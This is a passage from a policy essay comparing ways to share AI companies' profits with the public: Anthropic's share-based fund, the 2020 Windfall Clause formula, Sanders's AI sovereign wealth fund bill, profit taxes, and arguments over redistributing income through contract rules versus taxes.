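The fund is a limited-liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form so it could switch between kinds of giving. A private foundation in the United States must generally pay out about 5% of its assets each year, while a company like this one can wait indefinitely. Anthropic has not published a payout schedule.

Because Anthropic fully owns the fund, moving shares into it does not yet take them away from Anthropic. Any dividend on them would go from the company to its own subsidiary. Delaware law generally prevents a corporation from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls, so the fund's shares are unlikely to carry votes while Anthropic owns it. Other shareholders bear the cost, and outsiders benefit, only when the fund sells shares or gives them away. Until then, Anthropic has announced that it intends to give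 and has set aside shares to do so. No outside recipient has a contract it could enforce in court, and a subsidiary is unlikely to sue its parent.

Control of the fund therefore depends on control of Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, which is enough to choose the other three. Formally, the trust's directors could decide on additions to the fund and choose its managers. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The special share could also decide an ordinary stockholder vote held after the share sale, so the condition of stockholder approval may be easier to meet than it sounds.

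Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, including its founders' and employees' pledges (Associated Press, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, 2026). The new fund accounts for 5% of the shares, so about three-quarters of the total comes from outside it. About half of the employees take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge, and they and the founders may choose very different causes. The 20% is a large amount of philanthropy, but much of it will follow the preferences of people who work at one company, and nobody has promised that it will reach the workers Anthropic's software displaces.

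### Five per cent of the shares against the 2020 formula

A 5% stake and the 2020 formula can both be expressed as a yearly payment. Let *p* be a firm's profit as a percentage of GWP. If the firm pays out all its profit, a 5% stake receives 0.05*p*. For profits between 1% and 10% of GWP, the formula charges

0.009 + 0.20 × (*p* − 1) = 0.20*p* − 0.191.

The two are equal when 0.15*p* = 0.191, which gives *p* = 1.27. The shares pay more below that level, including on all profits under 1% of GWP, where the formula takes at most 1% of each dollar. With GWP at $120 trillion, the two arrangements compare as follows.

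| Annual profit | Profit as a share of GWP | Payment under the 2020 formula | Payment on 5% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $310 billion | 0.26% | $1.9 billion | $15.5 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | $60 billion |
| $1.53 trillion | 1.27% | $76 billion | $76 billion |
| $5 trillion | 4.17% | $771 billion | $250 billion |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.17 trillion | $600 billion |

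At Nvidia's current rate of operating income, shown in the first row, a 5% stake in the company would bring in about eight times as much as the formula. In the last row, the formula would bring in more than three times as much as the stake.

Several things reduce what the shares pay. The formula applies to profit before tax, while shareholders are paid from what is left afterwards. If the stake receives a fraction *y* of pre-tax profit, the two payments are equal at

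*p* = 0.191 ÷ (0.20 − *y*).

A 25% corporate tax cuts *y* from 5% to 3.75% and lowers the break-even point to 1.18% of GWP. If the firm also issues 25% more shares, the stake shrinks from 5% to 4%, *y* falls to 3% and the break-even point falls to 1.12%. If it then keeps half of its profit to invest, *y* falls to 1.5% and the break-even point to 1.03%. The break-even point moves little because the formula's 20% bracket starts at 1% of GWP, and above that level the formula soon pays more than any small stake would.

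If a company pays no dividends at all, the stake brings in no cash, and the formula pays more as soon as profit passes 0.1% of GWP. But retained profit still belongs to the shareholders, and if the company invests it well, the share price rises. A fund can then sell some of its shares to collect its part. Dilution need not be a loss either, because new investors pay for their shares, which leaves the fund with a smaller percentage of a company that has more money.

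Shares also pay the same amount however the profits are divided among firms. Stakes of 5% yield 0.45% of GWP whether ten firms each earn 0.9% of GWP or one firm earns 9%, whereas the formula collects far less from the ten firms than from the one. Stakes therefore protect better if AI profits are large but spread over several companies, provided all of those companies have given shares.

Shares could also provide money sooner. The formula would currently collect nothing from Anthropic or OpenAI, but 5% stakes in both would be worth over $100 billion at Anthropic's July valuation and OpenAI's November valuation. Those valuations already include investors' hopes of a windfall. A fund could sell shares now to help people who lose their jobs this year, but it would give up its part of the windfall on the shares it sold.

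For the company, the advantage of a windfall clause is that it costs nothing unless the profits arrive, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues thought directors could defend signing one. A gift of shares costs existing shareholders 5% of the company as soon as the company transfers them, which may explain why companies have offered such a small percentage.

A larger stake raises the break-even point considerably. If Anthropic's fund grew to 15% and the company paid out all its profit, the fund would receive more than the formula requires until profit reached 3.8% of GWP. For the OpenAI Foundation's 26%, the break-even point lies in the formula's top bracket, where the charge is 0.50*p* − 3.191. Setting this equal to 0.26*p* gives *p* = 13.3, or about $16 trillion a year at today's GWP. At any profit below that, the stake would pay more than the Windfall Clause, though critics regard it as poor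 compensation for the old cap.

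## Public ownership and taxes: the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

A tax, unlike a pledge, doesn't let a company decide whether to contribute or how much. On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make the largest AI companies give half of their shares to a public wealth fund. That is ten times the percentage OpenAI and Anthropic have offered.

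By mid-August the bill had one sponsor and had not moved beyond the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation-tracking service. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called passage unlikely under Republican control, but reported support in both parties and in the industry for sharing AI profits with the public. Progressives are already considering how a future administration could use government shareholdings, as Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*.

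### What the bill would require

The tax applies to any company with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or models whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nvidia and the large cloud providers would owe it, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the threshold is based on sales, a company that loses money would still have to pay.

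The company pays by issuing new shares to the fund. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, which would halve every existing owner's percentage. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake would become 13%. The fund would receive the same proportion of each class of share, so a founder whose special shares carry 60% of the votes would be left with 30%.

A company that also has other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days. Google, for example, would have to split its models and AI data centres from its search engine. An AI company also could not belong to any entity in another line of business. Read literally, this rule would force Amazon to give up its 14.6% of Anthropic. The Bell System took about two years to break up after the settlement, so 90 days looks unrealistic. The tax would fall due at the deadline even if the separation were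 unfinished.

Moving abroad would do little to help an AI company avoid the Act. If a foreign company takes over an American AI company, the Treasury would treat the foreign company as American if the American company's former shareholders own more than half of it, or if its managers mostly work in the United States and it does significant business there. A group with substantial business in its new home country would be exempt. The rules would not stop researchers from leaving to start a company elsewhere. Large business customers would also have to report what they spend on AI, which would help the tax authority find sellers that had not paid.

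Failing to file a return costs $1 million, a trivial sum for these companies. The penalty for handing over too few shares is much larger, because it uses a rate of 60% instead of the tax's 50%. On a literal reading, a company that handed over no shares would owe both the tax and the penalty, or about 71% of its shares.

A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's. No more than four could belong to the same party. They could not own AI shares or take a job with an AI company for five years after leaving. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though the Supreme Court has weakened such protections in recent years.

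### Whether it could pay $1,000 a person

Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The payment would be yearly, although the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) made it monthly. The arithmetic is right:

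0.05 × $7 trillion = $350 billion, and $350 billion ÷ 340 million people = $1,029.

But the 5% is a proportion of the fund's market value, and a high share price does not by itself produce cash. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion, and many of them pay none. If dividends averaged 1% of the shares' value, the fund would receive $70 billion, enough for $206 a person.

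| Dividends as a share of market value | Per person, fund worth $7 trillion | Per person, fund worth $3.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,029 | $515 |
| 2% | $412 | $206 |
| 1% | $206 | $103 |

Nvidia could supply a large part of the money. If it kept returning $28.1 billion a quarter to shareholders, but did so entirely through dividends, the fund's half would be $56 billion a year, or $165 a person.

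The commission could apparently also choose to sell the fund's shares. Under the bill, no payout may require a sale, but the bill does not ban selling. If dividends brought in 1% and the commission sold 4% of the fund's holdings each year to make up the rest of the payout, the fund's half of each company would shrink to a quarter in about 17 years, and the public would give up votes as well as capital.

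Congress would also have to provide the money every year. The bill authorises it to spend 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care, education and housing, but an authorisation does not itself provide the money. A later Congress could also spend it all on services and make no direct payments.

The $7 trillion figure is also uncertain. It implies that the companies' AI businesses are worth $14 trillion, and investors might value them at less once a commission with aims other than profit held half the votes. As half-owner, the fund would bear half of any fall in value, and the payments would shrink with it. Sanders's office wrote that if values fell, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government", but this is true only in the sense that taxpayers would not have paid for the shares.

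A fund that held only AI shares would normally be a poor investment for the public. Its one merit here is that it would be worth most if AI companies did extremely well, which may be when the most people have lost wages to AI. It would not help if AI displaced workers but competition kept the developers' profits low.

### The case for taking shares

Sanders told the Senate that the tax would fall not on profits but on "something that is far more valuable than that: the stock", as Thomson Reuters reported in *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. This is correct for the developers, since half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would together be worth about $1.1 trillion at their valuations in the second half of 2026. The initial transfer takes no cash out of the company and does not raise the cost of serving a customer, so it should have little effect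 on prices. The public also does not have to wait for a windfall, or sue for its share after one.

The bill's findings justify the tax by stating that AI derives its value from books, code, conversations and other work produced over generations. The law professors Sarah Polcz and Jeremy Bearer-Friend also argue for taxing AI because it draws on the public's creative work. A tax can benefit people who would never receive licence fees, such as someone who spent years answering questions on a forum. But the argument that AI draws on the public's work does not explain why the public's share should be half. It is also weaker for chip makers, whose products depend much less on anyone's writing.

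The better argument for so large a stake is control, which the Windfall Clause would leave with a firm's owners. With half the votes, Sanders's commission could block anything that needs a majority of shareholders, and it would need only one small shareholder's support to win a vote. It would place as many directors on each board as its shares allowed. These directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit without being sued by shareholders, because the bill overrides the duties that make directors of an ordinary Delaware company cautious about such choices.

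Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but a separate provision of the bill could make that difficult. The commission may not vote its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete, and AI developers compete largely on speed. The commission could slow one company, which would then fall behind the others. In a race like the one Armstrong and colleagues modelled, the useful power would be to slow all the companies together, which the bill seems not to allow.

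The companies have not welcomed the bill's version of the idea. The bill lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk among the industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund, but Musk's quoted remark is about government cheques and doesn't mention a fund. In the NPR interview *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders said Sam Altman "was not enthusiastic" about the idea.

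### How the tax would affect new investment

If Congress could take half of every company's shares once and convince everyone that it would never do so again, the effect on investment might be small, because the tax would fall only on investments already made. Sanders's summary of the bill describes the tax as one-time, but under the bill's text, whenever a company issues shares after the first payment, it must issue the same number to the fund, free of charge.

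Suppose a company is worth *V* after the first payment, so the fund and the private owners each hold *V*/2. The company sells new shares to raise an amount *R* for a project that adds *X* to its value. The new investors will pay *R* only for shares worth *R*. The fund still owns half of everything, so the existing private owners are left with

(*V* + *X*)/2 − *R*.

They gain only if this is more than *V*/2, so the project must be worth more than twice what it costs (*X* > 2*R*).

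For example, a company worth $800 billion wants to sell $80 billion of shares to build a data centre that would add $120 billion to its value. The project would create $40 billion of value, but the private owners' stake would fall from $400 billion to $380 billion and the fund's would rise to $460 billion, so the private owners would vote against it. The commission could vote for it with its half of the shares, but new investors might hesitate to invest in a company whose public owner could approve another sale at their expense.

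Borrowing or spending retained profits avoids the problem, because the fund and the other shareholders then share the cost. Nvidia could do this easily. OpenAI and Anthropic rely much more on selling shares, and OpenAI also pays its staff partly in shares. The rule would therefore hurt the newer companies most and might leave the industry more concentrated. A better rule would have the fund pay for its half of each new share issue. That would bring the break-even point back to *X* = *R*, but the fund would need cash.

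Start-ups would also face a sudden jump in what they owe. A company with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with sales of $201 million would owe a 50% stake in itself. The 2020 formula has no such jump. An investor who needs a successful start-up to return ten times the original investment would have to find one that could return twenty times before the transfer. The Center Square reported critics' warnings that the bill would handicap American AI companies and drive work abroad. The extra burden on new shares makes the warnings plausible, although the size of the effect would depend on how many investors have better alternatives.

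### Property rights and the government's two roles

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Courts do not normally regard a tax as a taking, so putting the transfer in the tax code has a legal advantage. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court found a taking where officials had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% of it in one year. Sanders's supporters could answer that the raisin rule was not a tax, and that the fund would receive new shares that nobody had owned before. Existing owners may still see this as a taking, because the new shares would halve their percentage stakes.

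The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. Excise taxes, which fall on an activity, are exempt, which is probably why the bill calls its levy an excise on AI activity. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an excise on doing business as a corporation, with the amount based on income. A levy of half of a company's shares is far from anything the Court has approved. In *Moore v. United States* (2024) the justices upheld a tax on some undistributed foreign profits but expressly left open whether Congress may tax wealth. If the courts required compensation, buying the shares would cost about $7 trillion, more than the federal government collects in a year.

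The government's conflict of interest as both owner and regulator would be far larger if it held half of the shares than if it held 5%. If a safety rule lowered AI share prices by 10%, a payout of 5% of the fund's value would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 for each American. Voters would notice the smaller cheque sooner than they would notice that the rule had prevented an accident. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objected that the plan would give the government incentives to keep the companies from ever failing. The bill forbids the commission to rescue a failing company with the fund's money, but Congress could still use other money.

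The commission's stated goals, however, include safety but not profit, beyond keeping the fund solvent, so it might be a conscientious owner. The greater danger is Congress, which would write the safety laws while depending on the payouts. Non-voting shares would not remove this conflict of interest, because they would pay the same dividends.

### Federal stakes without a general law

President Trump has also talked about giving Americans a stake in AI, through deals with individual companies. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reported that industry sources in June 2026 guessed companies might voluntarily give stakes of 1% to 5%. If Sanders's $14 trillion estimate is right, 5% of every company would be worth $700 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American $103 a year, and the dividends from the shares might not cover that.

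Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* described two ways Trump's officials have considered passing on the money: a sovereign wealth fund and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Tom's Hardware reported in *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* that Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash. An account that holds shares would give a child part of the ownership early, but it would not help an adult who lost a job next year.

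The government already owns shares in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. One is the chip maker Intel, which gave the government a 9.9% stake and warrants in 2025. Papers prepared for Intel's board show that the company was under pressure to agree. A government lawyer had told its finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*. The government had leverage because it controlled grants that Intel was counting on.

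Trump has since mused about the government taking a stake in Nvidia, and White House officials have said people should take this seriously. The government also has leverage over Nvidia because it decides where the company may export its chips. Sanders's bill would take far more, but under a published rule that applied to every large AI company. Separate deals with individual companies let a president demand more from those that are out of favour, and they do not guarantee citizens any of the returns.

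### Taxing profits instead

An ordinary profit tax would raise money without any vote on company boards. At Nvidia's current operating income of about $310 billion a year, a ten-percentage-point surcharge would bring in $31 billion, about sixteen times what the company would owe under the 2020 formula.

| Arrangement | Yearly cash from Nvidia | From OpenAI and Anthropic today |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 windfall formula | $1.9 billion | Nothing |
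| Ten-point surcharge on profit | $31 billion | Nothing |
| Half of the shares | $56 billion, if all current payments to shareholders were dividends | No cash, but shares worth about $1.1 trillion |

In money terms, owning half of a company is much like a 50% tax on the profits it distributes. The company would first pay federal corporate tax at 21%, and the fund would own half of the other 79%. If the company paid out everything, the government would end up with

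21% + 0.5 × 79% = 60.5%

of the original profit, before any state taxes.

An excess-profits tax is narrower because it applies only to profit above a normal return on the money invested. If a company has $100 billion invested, a normal return of 10% and a profit of $60 billion, the first $10 billion is exempt and a 50% tax on the remaining $50 billion raises $25 billion. A new project that would earn exactly 10% owes no extra tax, so the company still has reason to pursue it. A normal return is hard to define in a risky industry. An investor who backs ten AI companies and expects nine to fail needs a very large return from the tenth. A tax that takes half of that gain without refunding any of the losses on the other nine would discourage investment in all ten.

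The United States imposed a windfall profit tax on oil in 1980. It took up to 70% of the difference between the selling price of a barrel and a base price set in law, so it was a tax on the price of oil rather than on profits. The government had projected revenue of $393 billion, but oil prices fell, and the tax had raised only about $80 billion when Congress repealed it in 1988. The Congressional Research Service later estimated that it had reduced American oil production by 1.2% to 8%.

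Britain's windfall tax of 1997 worked better. The government charged it once, on utilities that the state had sold too cheaply, at 23% of the difference between each company's sale price and a value calculated from its early profits. The tax raised about £5.2 billion, much of which paid for a programme for unemployed people. Companies could not reduce their bills by investing less, because the formula used past profits.

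For existing companies, the first payment under Sanders's bill resembles the British tax. The later payments on new shares are closer to the American oil tax, since a company can avoid them by doing less of what triggers them. The oil tax also raised far less than forecast because the forecast assumed that oil prices would stay high, which is a reason to be careful with the $7 trillion figure.

### Norway, Alaska and the comparison with oil

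Sanders's office pointed to Norway and Alaska as places where ordinary people already benefit from national wealth. Norway's fund, worth about $2 trillion, holds the state's income from oil and gas. It invests only abroad, in thousands of companies, and usually owns a small percentage of each. The government typically spends about 3% of the fund's value a year, in line with the expected return after inflation. The money goes into the national budget, and Norwegians receive no cheques.

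Alaska sends its residents cheques from its fund, and their size has varied a great deal. According to the bill, each resident received $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The fund has over $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 people. That is almost six times as much per person as Sanders's fund would have, at about $20,600 per American. Alaska still paid only $1,000 in 2025 because the state spends much of the fund's income on public services. Texas and New Mexico use their funds mainly for education, as Fortune noted. Congress would also be tempted to spend the fund's income on public services instead of cheques.

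Alaska also limits its yearly withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's value, but it averages that value over five years, whereas Sanders's bill averages it over one. If AI shares lost half their value and stayed there, yearly withdrawals under the bill would soon fall by half, while Alaska's method would spread the fall over several years. Alaska can also raise the cash by selling part of a varied portfolio without giving up control of anything.

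Oil is a poor comparison for AI because Norway owned the oil under its seabed before any company drilled for it, so it could set terms for companies that wanted to extract it. AI companies built their models with private money, and the public's claim rests on the disputed value of its contribution to the training data. Researchers and much of the computing can also move to another country, unlike an oil field.

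Norway taxes oil companies' profits at a marginal rate of 78%, higher than the rate Sanders proposes, and companies still drill, partly because the state bears a similar proportion of the costs. Companies can deduct investment quickly, and the state refunds much of the tax value of their losses. Sanders's fund would take half the value of each new share issue without paying for any of it. Norway also invests the income from one risky industry in shares of many others, while Sanders's fund would keep its wealth in AI unless the commission chose to sell.

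### National taxes and people in other countries

The bill's findings state that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but the bill's payments are only for people in the United States. A translator in Kenya who may have contributed to the training data, and may lose work to the resulting model, would receive nothing. If the fund paid out $350 billion and divided it among everyone alive, each person would get about $43.

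Other governments could tax the AI companies' sales in their own countries, but they have little power to take shares in an American company. A proposed international treaty would give them a claim on some of its profits. Under the plan, which the OECD led, countries where a very large multinational has its customers could tax a quarter of its profit above 10% of revenue. For Nvidia, with revenue running at about $463 billion a year, that would be

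0.25 × ($310 billion − $46 billion) = $66 billion

of profit. At a tax rate of 25%, those countries would collect about $16.5 billion. But the treaty cannot take effect without the United States, which has not ratified it. Even if it did, the countries with the most customers would gain most, and the poorest countries buy few chips.

A company can use a windfall clause to promise money to people in any country, but the clause lacks a tax's legitimacy and force. A tax binds every company within the state's reach, and voters can remove the government that spends the revenue. People abroad cannot vote in that state, so any money they receive from the tax depends on the generosity of its voters.

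Congress could combine the two by collecting shares through a tax and reserving part of the income for people abroad. A tenth of $350 billion would be $35 billion, or about $44 for each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty. At a 1% dividend yield, the amount per person would be less than $9.

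## Whether rules about contracts can redistribute income

A profit tax or a windfall clause moves money only after a firm has earned it. Huang and Manning argue in their essay for CIP that this may be too late. A firm whose profits exceeded 1% of gross world product would have enormous political influence and could use it to protect its wealth. Automation would make this worse, because owners who no longer need a large workforce have less reason to compromise with workers. The resulting inequality would weaken democracy, which would then do less to reduce it.

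Huang and Manning therefore want to act while ordinary people still have some economic and political power. They suggest better rewards for the people whose labour goes into AI, steering AI towards uses such as education and health, making new models work in more languages before release, and building internet infrastructure in places that lack it. They admit that some of this has drawbacks. For example, tax incentives that favoured personal assistants over API access for large firms might slow growth for a time.

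Most of these ideas would also cost public money, so governments would still need taxes. Changing the terms of private contracts seems to avoid this problem, because a law could make AI firms pay data owners or compensate customers directly. The Baldy Center's *Ending Income Inequality* (2026), a podcast about a book by the law professor Matthew Dimick, makes the related point that legal rules shape incomes before anyone pays tax. But many economists who study law think that using contract rules to redistribute income wastes money, and that sellers can undo the rules by changing their prices.

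### Why a tax may do the same job at lower cost

*Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) makes the best-known case against redistributing income through legal rules. Suppose that high earners pay income tax at 30%, and that a legal rule takes another 1% of their income and gives it to the poor. A high earner keeps 69 cents of each extra dollar. If the government repeals the rule and raises the tax to 31%, the high earner still keeps 69 cents and has the same reason to work. The poor can receive the same amount, without any waste the rule caused.

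Scholars now call the case for redistributing income through taxes rather than legal rules the double-distortion argument. An income tax and a redistributive rule both discourage work, because both take more from people who earn more. The rule also distorts the activity it regulates.

Kaplow and Shavell illustrated this with accidents. Under an efficient rule, people who cause accidents pay for the harm, and everyone's accident costs average $1,000. An alternative rule sets higher damages for rich people and lower damages for poor ones. It leaves someone with no income $500 better off and someone earning $100,000 $1,000 worse off, with everyone else in proportion. It also makes the rich too careful and the poor too careless, which wastes money.

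In the table, the government starts with a 20% tax on income above $10,000 and pays people below that level 20% of the shortfall. It then brings back the efficient rule and raises the tax rate to 21.5%. A minus sign means the person receives money.

| Income | Tax, with redistributive rule | Accident costs | Total | New tax, with efficient rule | Accident costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
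| $0 | −$2,000 | $500 | −$1,500 | −$2,500 | $1,000 | −$1,500 |
| $100,000 | $18,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $19,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Average, if incomes are spread evenly | $8,000 | $1,250 | $9,250 | $8,250 | $1,000 | $9,250 |

Everyone ends up with the same total as before and the same reason to work, but the government collects an extra $250 per person. It can return that money and make everyone better off.

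The idea that inequality should be reduced only through taxes and transfers came out of research on taxation in the 1970s and became very influential, according to Curran's *Optimal Techniques of Redistribution* (1997). In *Redistributing Optimally* (2003), Logue and Avraham thought it a "safe bet" that most legal economists held this view. They would make taxes the main tool but not the only one, partly because income is an imperfect measure of how well someone's life is going.

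Kaplow and Shavell limited their argument to the overall distribution of income and left out claims about what people deserve. A writer who wants payment because an AI firm used her book is making a claim about what she deserves, and she would have the same claim if she were rich. The argument also assumes that one government can tax some people and give the money to those who need it, which no government can do for shareholders in California and workers in Kenya.

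### Who pays for a mandatory term

Buyers and sellers can change the price of their next deal when the law changes, whereas drivers do not negotiate with the strangers they might hit. If a law makes breaking a contract more expensive for sellers, economists expect sellers to charge more. Craswell points out in *Promises and prices* that this need not hurt buyers, because they also get better protection. They gain if that protection is worth more to them than the price increase.

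A hypothetical AI service has 100 potential customers. The most that each would pay ranges evenly from $0 to $100, and the ten willing to pay the most are also the richest. Each customer costs $20 to serve. A new law requires sellers to compensate customers for outages, which adds $10 to the cost of serving each customer. Compensation is worth $15 to the richer customers, who lose more when the service fails, and $4 to the poorer ones.

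Under competition the price equals the cost, so the law raises both from $20 to $30. Before the law, a monopolist that charges *P* earns (*P* − 20)(100 − *P*), which is highest when the price is $60. After the law, it earns (*P* − 30)(104 − *P*), because the poorer customers are willing to pay $4 more, and the best price is $67.

| | Price before and after | Each richer customer | Each poorer customer who stays | Seller's profit |
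|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $20, then $30 | Gains $5 | Loses $6 | Zero throughout |
| Monopoly | $60, then $67 | Gains $8 | Loses $3 | Falls from $1,600 to $1,369 |

Six of the poorer customers also stop buying under competition, and three do under monopoly. The law takes money from the monopolist, but only the richer customers benefit. If poorer customers valued the compensation at more than $10, they would gain too, but the monopolist could then have made money by offering it without a law. A law is more useful where customers do not read the contract, since a seller has little reason to offer a benefit that nobody notices.

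Craswell describes one case in which sellers could not raise their prices at all. It requires that the customers closest to leaving place no value on the protection, and that sellers be unable to leave the market or reduce their sales. Nobody has confirmed that such a market exists. The monopolist in the example would still add $5 to the price if poorer customers thought the compensation worthless, because it would rather lose a few of them than bear the whole cost.

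The government could also freeze the price. If the monopolist has to provide compensation and keep charging $60, each poorer customer gains $4 and each richer one gains $15. The monopolist's profit falls but is still $1,320, so it stays in business. Competitive sellers held to their old price of $20 would lose $10 on every customer and stop selling.

But a government that can freeze the price can also lower it. At a price of $50 with no compensation, every customer gains $10 and the monopolist earns $1,500. The poorer customers and the seller both do better than with compensation and a frozen price. Kaplow and Shavell made the same point in a footnote, writing that contract rules can redistribute income if the state also controls prices, but that the state can then redistribute through the price control itself.

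Mandatory terms can also move money between customers, even in a competitive market. If compensation costs sellers $16 for each poorer customer and $4 for each richer one, and there are equal numbers of each, sellers add $10 to everyone's price. Poorer customers then get $16 of protection for $10, and richer customers pay the other $6. Money moves from poorer to richer customers instead if richer customers claim more, as they probably would if compensation depended on lost earnings.

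### Profits that nobody needs to be paid

The double-distortion argument is weaker if a rule only divides money that would exist anyway. *Law, Taxes, Inequality, and Surplus* (Guttentag, 2022) calls such money a surplus, the amount by which something's value exceeds its cost. Guttentag imagines harmless meteorites, each worth $100, that roll across several people's land before they stop. The law could give each meteorite to the owner of the land where it stops, or to the poorest person whose land it crossed.

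A rule that gives ownership of a meteorite to the poorest person discourages people from earning more, as an income tax does. It doesn't distort behavior in any other way, because nobody can attract a meteorite, so the better method depends on practical costs. In Guttentag's example, both methods lose $5 by discouraging work. The tax brings $18 of benefit and costs $15 to run, for a net loss of $2. The ownership rule reaches fewer people, so it brings only $15 of benefit, but it costs $8 to run, for a net gain of $2. Guttentag chose these numbers, so they show only that a legal rule can be better.

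AI profits differ from meteorites because companies spend billions of dollars trying to earn them. If a law took all the profit from a successful model, developers would have no financial reason to train the next one. Only profit beyond what investors need in return for their money and risk is a surplus in Guttentag's sense.

Guttentag adds, however, that competition for a surplus can be wasteful. Under the law of salvage, someone who rescues a ship's cargo receives somewhat more than the cost of the rescue, but not necessarily the cargo's full value. A larger reward could attract so many rescuers that their combined costs would use it up. If several AI developers are spending too much to win the same market, a smaller reward might reduce that spending, much as a windfall clause is supposed to slow a race.

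The surplus is hard to measure. *Inframarginalism and the Distributive Corollary of the Coase Theorem* argues that tax authorities cannot learn its size unless someone changes the rules in a particular market and observes the result. For example, a regulator could raise a fee in small steps and watch whether developers supplied less. But the effect on supply could take years to appear, because a developer might cut spending on its next model while continuing to sell its current one.

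### Other exceptions

Kaplow and Shavell (2000) accepted that under different assumptions some changes to legal rules could help the income tax redistribute more efficiently, but they thought this would happen only very indirectly. For example, a rule that discouraged a leisure activity might lead people to work a little more. That would justify a rule against popular leisure activities, whoever enjoyed them, but not a rule against whatever the rich buy.

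Goldin and Liscow (2026), in *When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?*, take the exceptions more seriously. They list several conditions under which an inefficient rule might be worth having even alongside an income tax:

- **Preferences or behaviour that vary with income.** If people with high earning power like a product for reasons other than having more money, a rule that makes it dearer reaches them even if they decide to earn less.
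- **Incentives that people do not notice.** A hidden charge on high earners may discourage work less than a visible tax. Kaplow and Shavell had answered that people would notice a large charge, and might just as easily overestimate it.
- **Tax avoidance.** A company can book its profit in a country with low taxes, but a fee due at each sale does not depend on where the profit ends up.
- **Rules about activities that produce income.** A rule about employment or investment affects what people earn in the first place, so its effects are harder to separate from those of the tax.

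Tax avoidance may be the most relevant issue for AI companies, since much of their value lies in software and other assets whose legal ownership they can move to another country.

Sometimes two rules are equally efficient but one helps poorer people. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, gives the example of a polluting factory, which will take the right amount of care whether the law makes it pay for all the harm it causes or only for harm caused by carelessness. If the factory's owners are richer than its neighbours, making them pay for all the harm redistributes income without any loss of efficiency. An earlier work by Liscow argues that a legal rule can sometimes take account of things other than income that a tax system handles badly. For example, a tax return does not record whose writing a developer used.

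Liscow (2022) accepts the double-distortion argument in theory but considers what redistribution voters will support. People who oppose higher taxes might still agree that a company should pay for what it uses. Comparing a legal rule with an ideal tax is not very useful if that tax will never pass.

Weisbach (2024) objects that politicians who are allowed to use legal rules to help the poor may also use them to help the rich. For example, one government might pass a rule that moves $100 million from AI firms to their customers and wastes $10 million. The next might pass a rule that moves $100 million back and wastes another $10 million. Together, the two rules would waste $20 million and redistribute nothing. Governments also reverse each other's taxes, so the objection is strongest against very wasteful rules.

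### Whether contract law can be neutral

The law professor Anthony Kronman argued in 1980 that contract law already redistributes wealth, whereas the arguments above treat redistribution as something a legislature might add. Courts must decide which advantages one party may use against another. They forbid threats and lies, but often let a buyer profit from knowing more than the seller. Each of these choices makes some people richer and others poorer. Kronman thought that taxes and contract rules both had drawbacks as ways to redistribute, and that the better choice depended on the facts of each case.

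Jimenez argues in *Distributive Justice and Contract Law* that a judge who wants only to apply the law still affects who gets what. Most contracts leave gaps, and courts fill them with default terms. A court usually picks the term that the parties would probably have chosen, but it may instead pick one that they would dislike, to encourage people to write clearer contracts. Whichever term it picks, one party will be better off.

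Jimenez is right that every rule has some effect on distribution, but the effect may be small or brief. An AI company can use its standard terms to replace a default rule it dislikes. A judge who cannot avoid affecting incomes may still have good reason to choose the efficient rule and leave helping the poor to the tax system.

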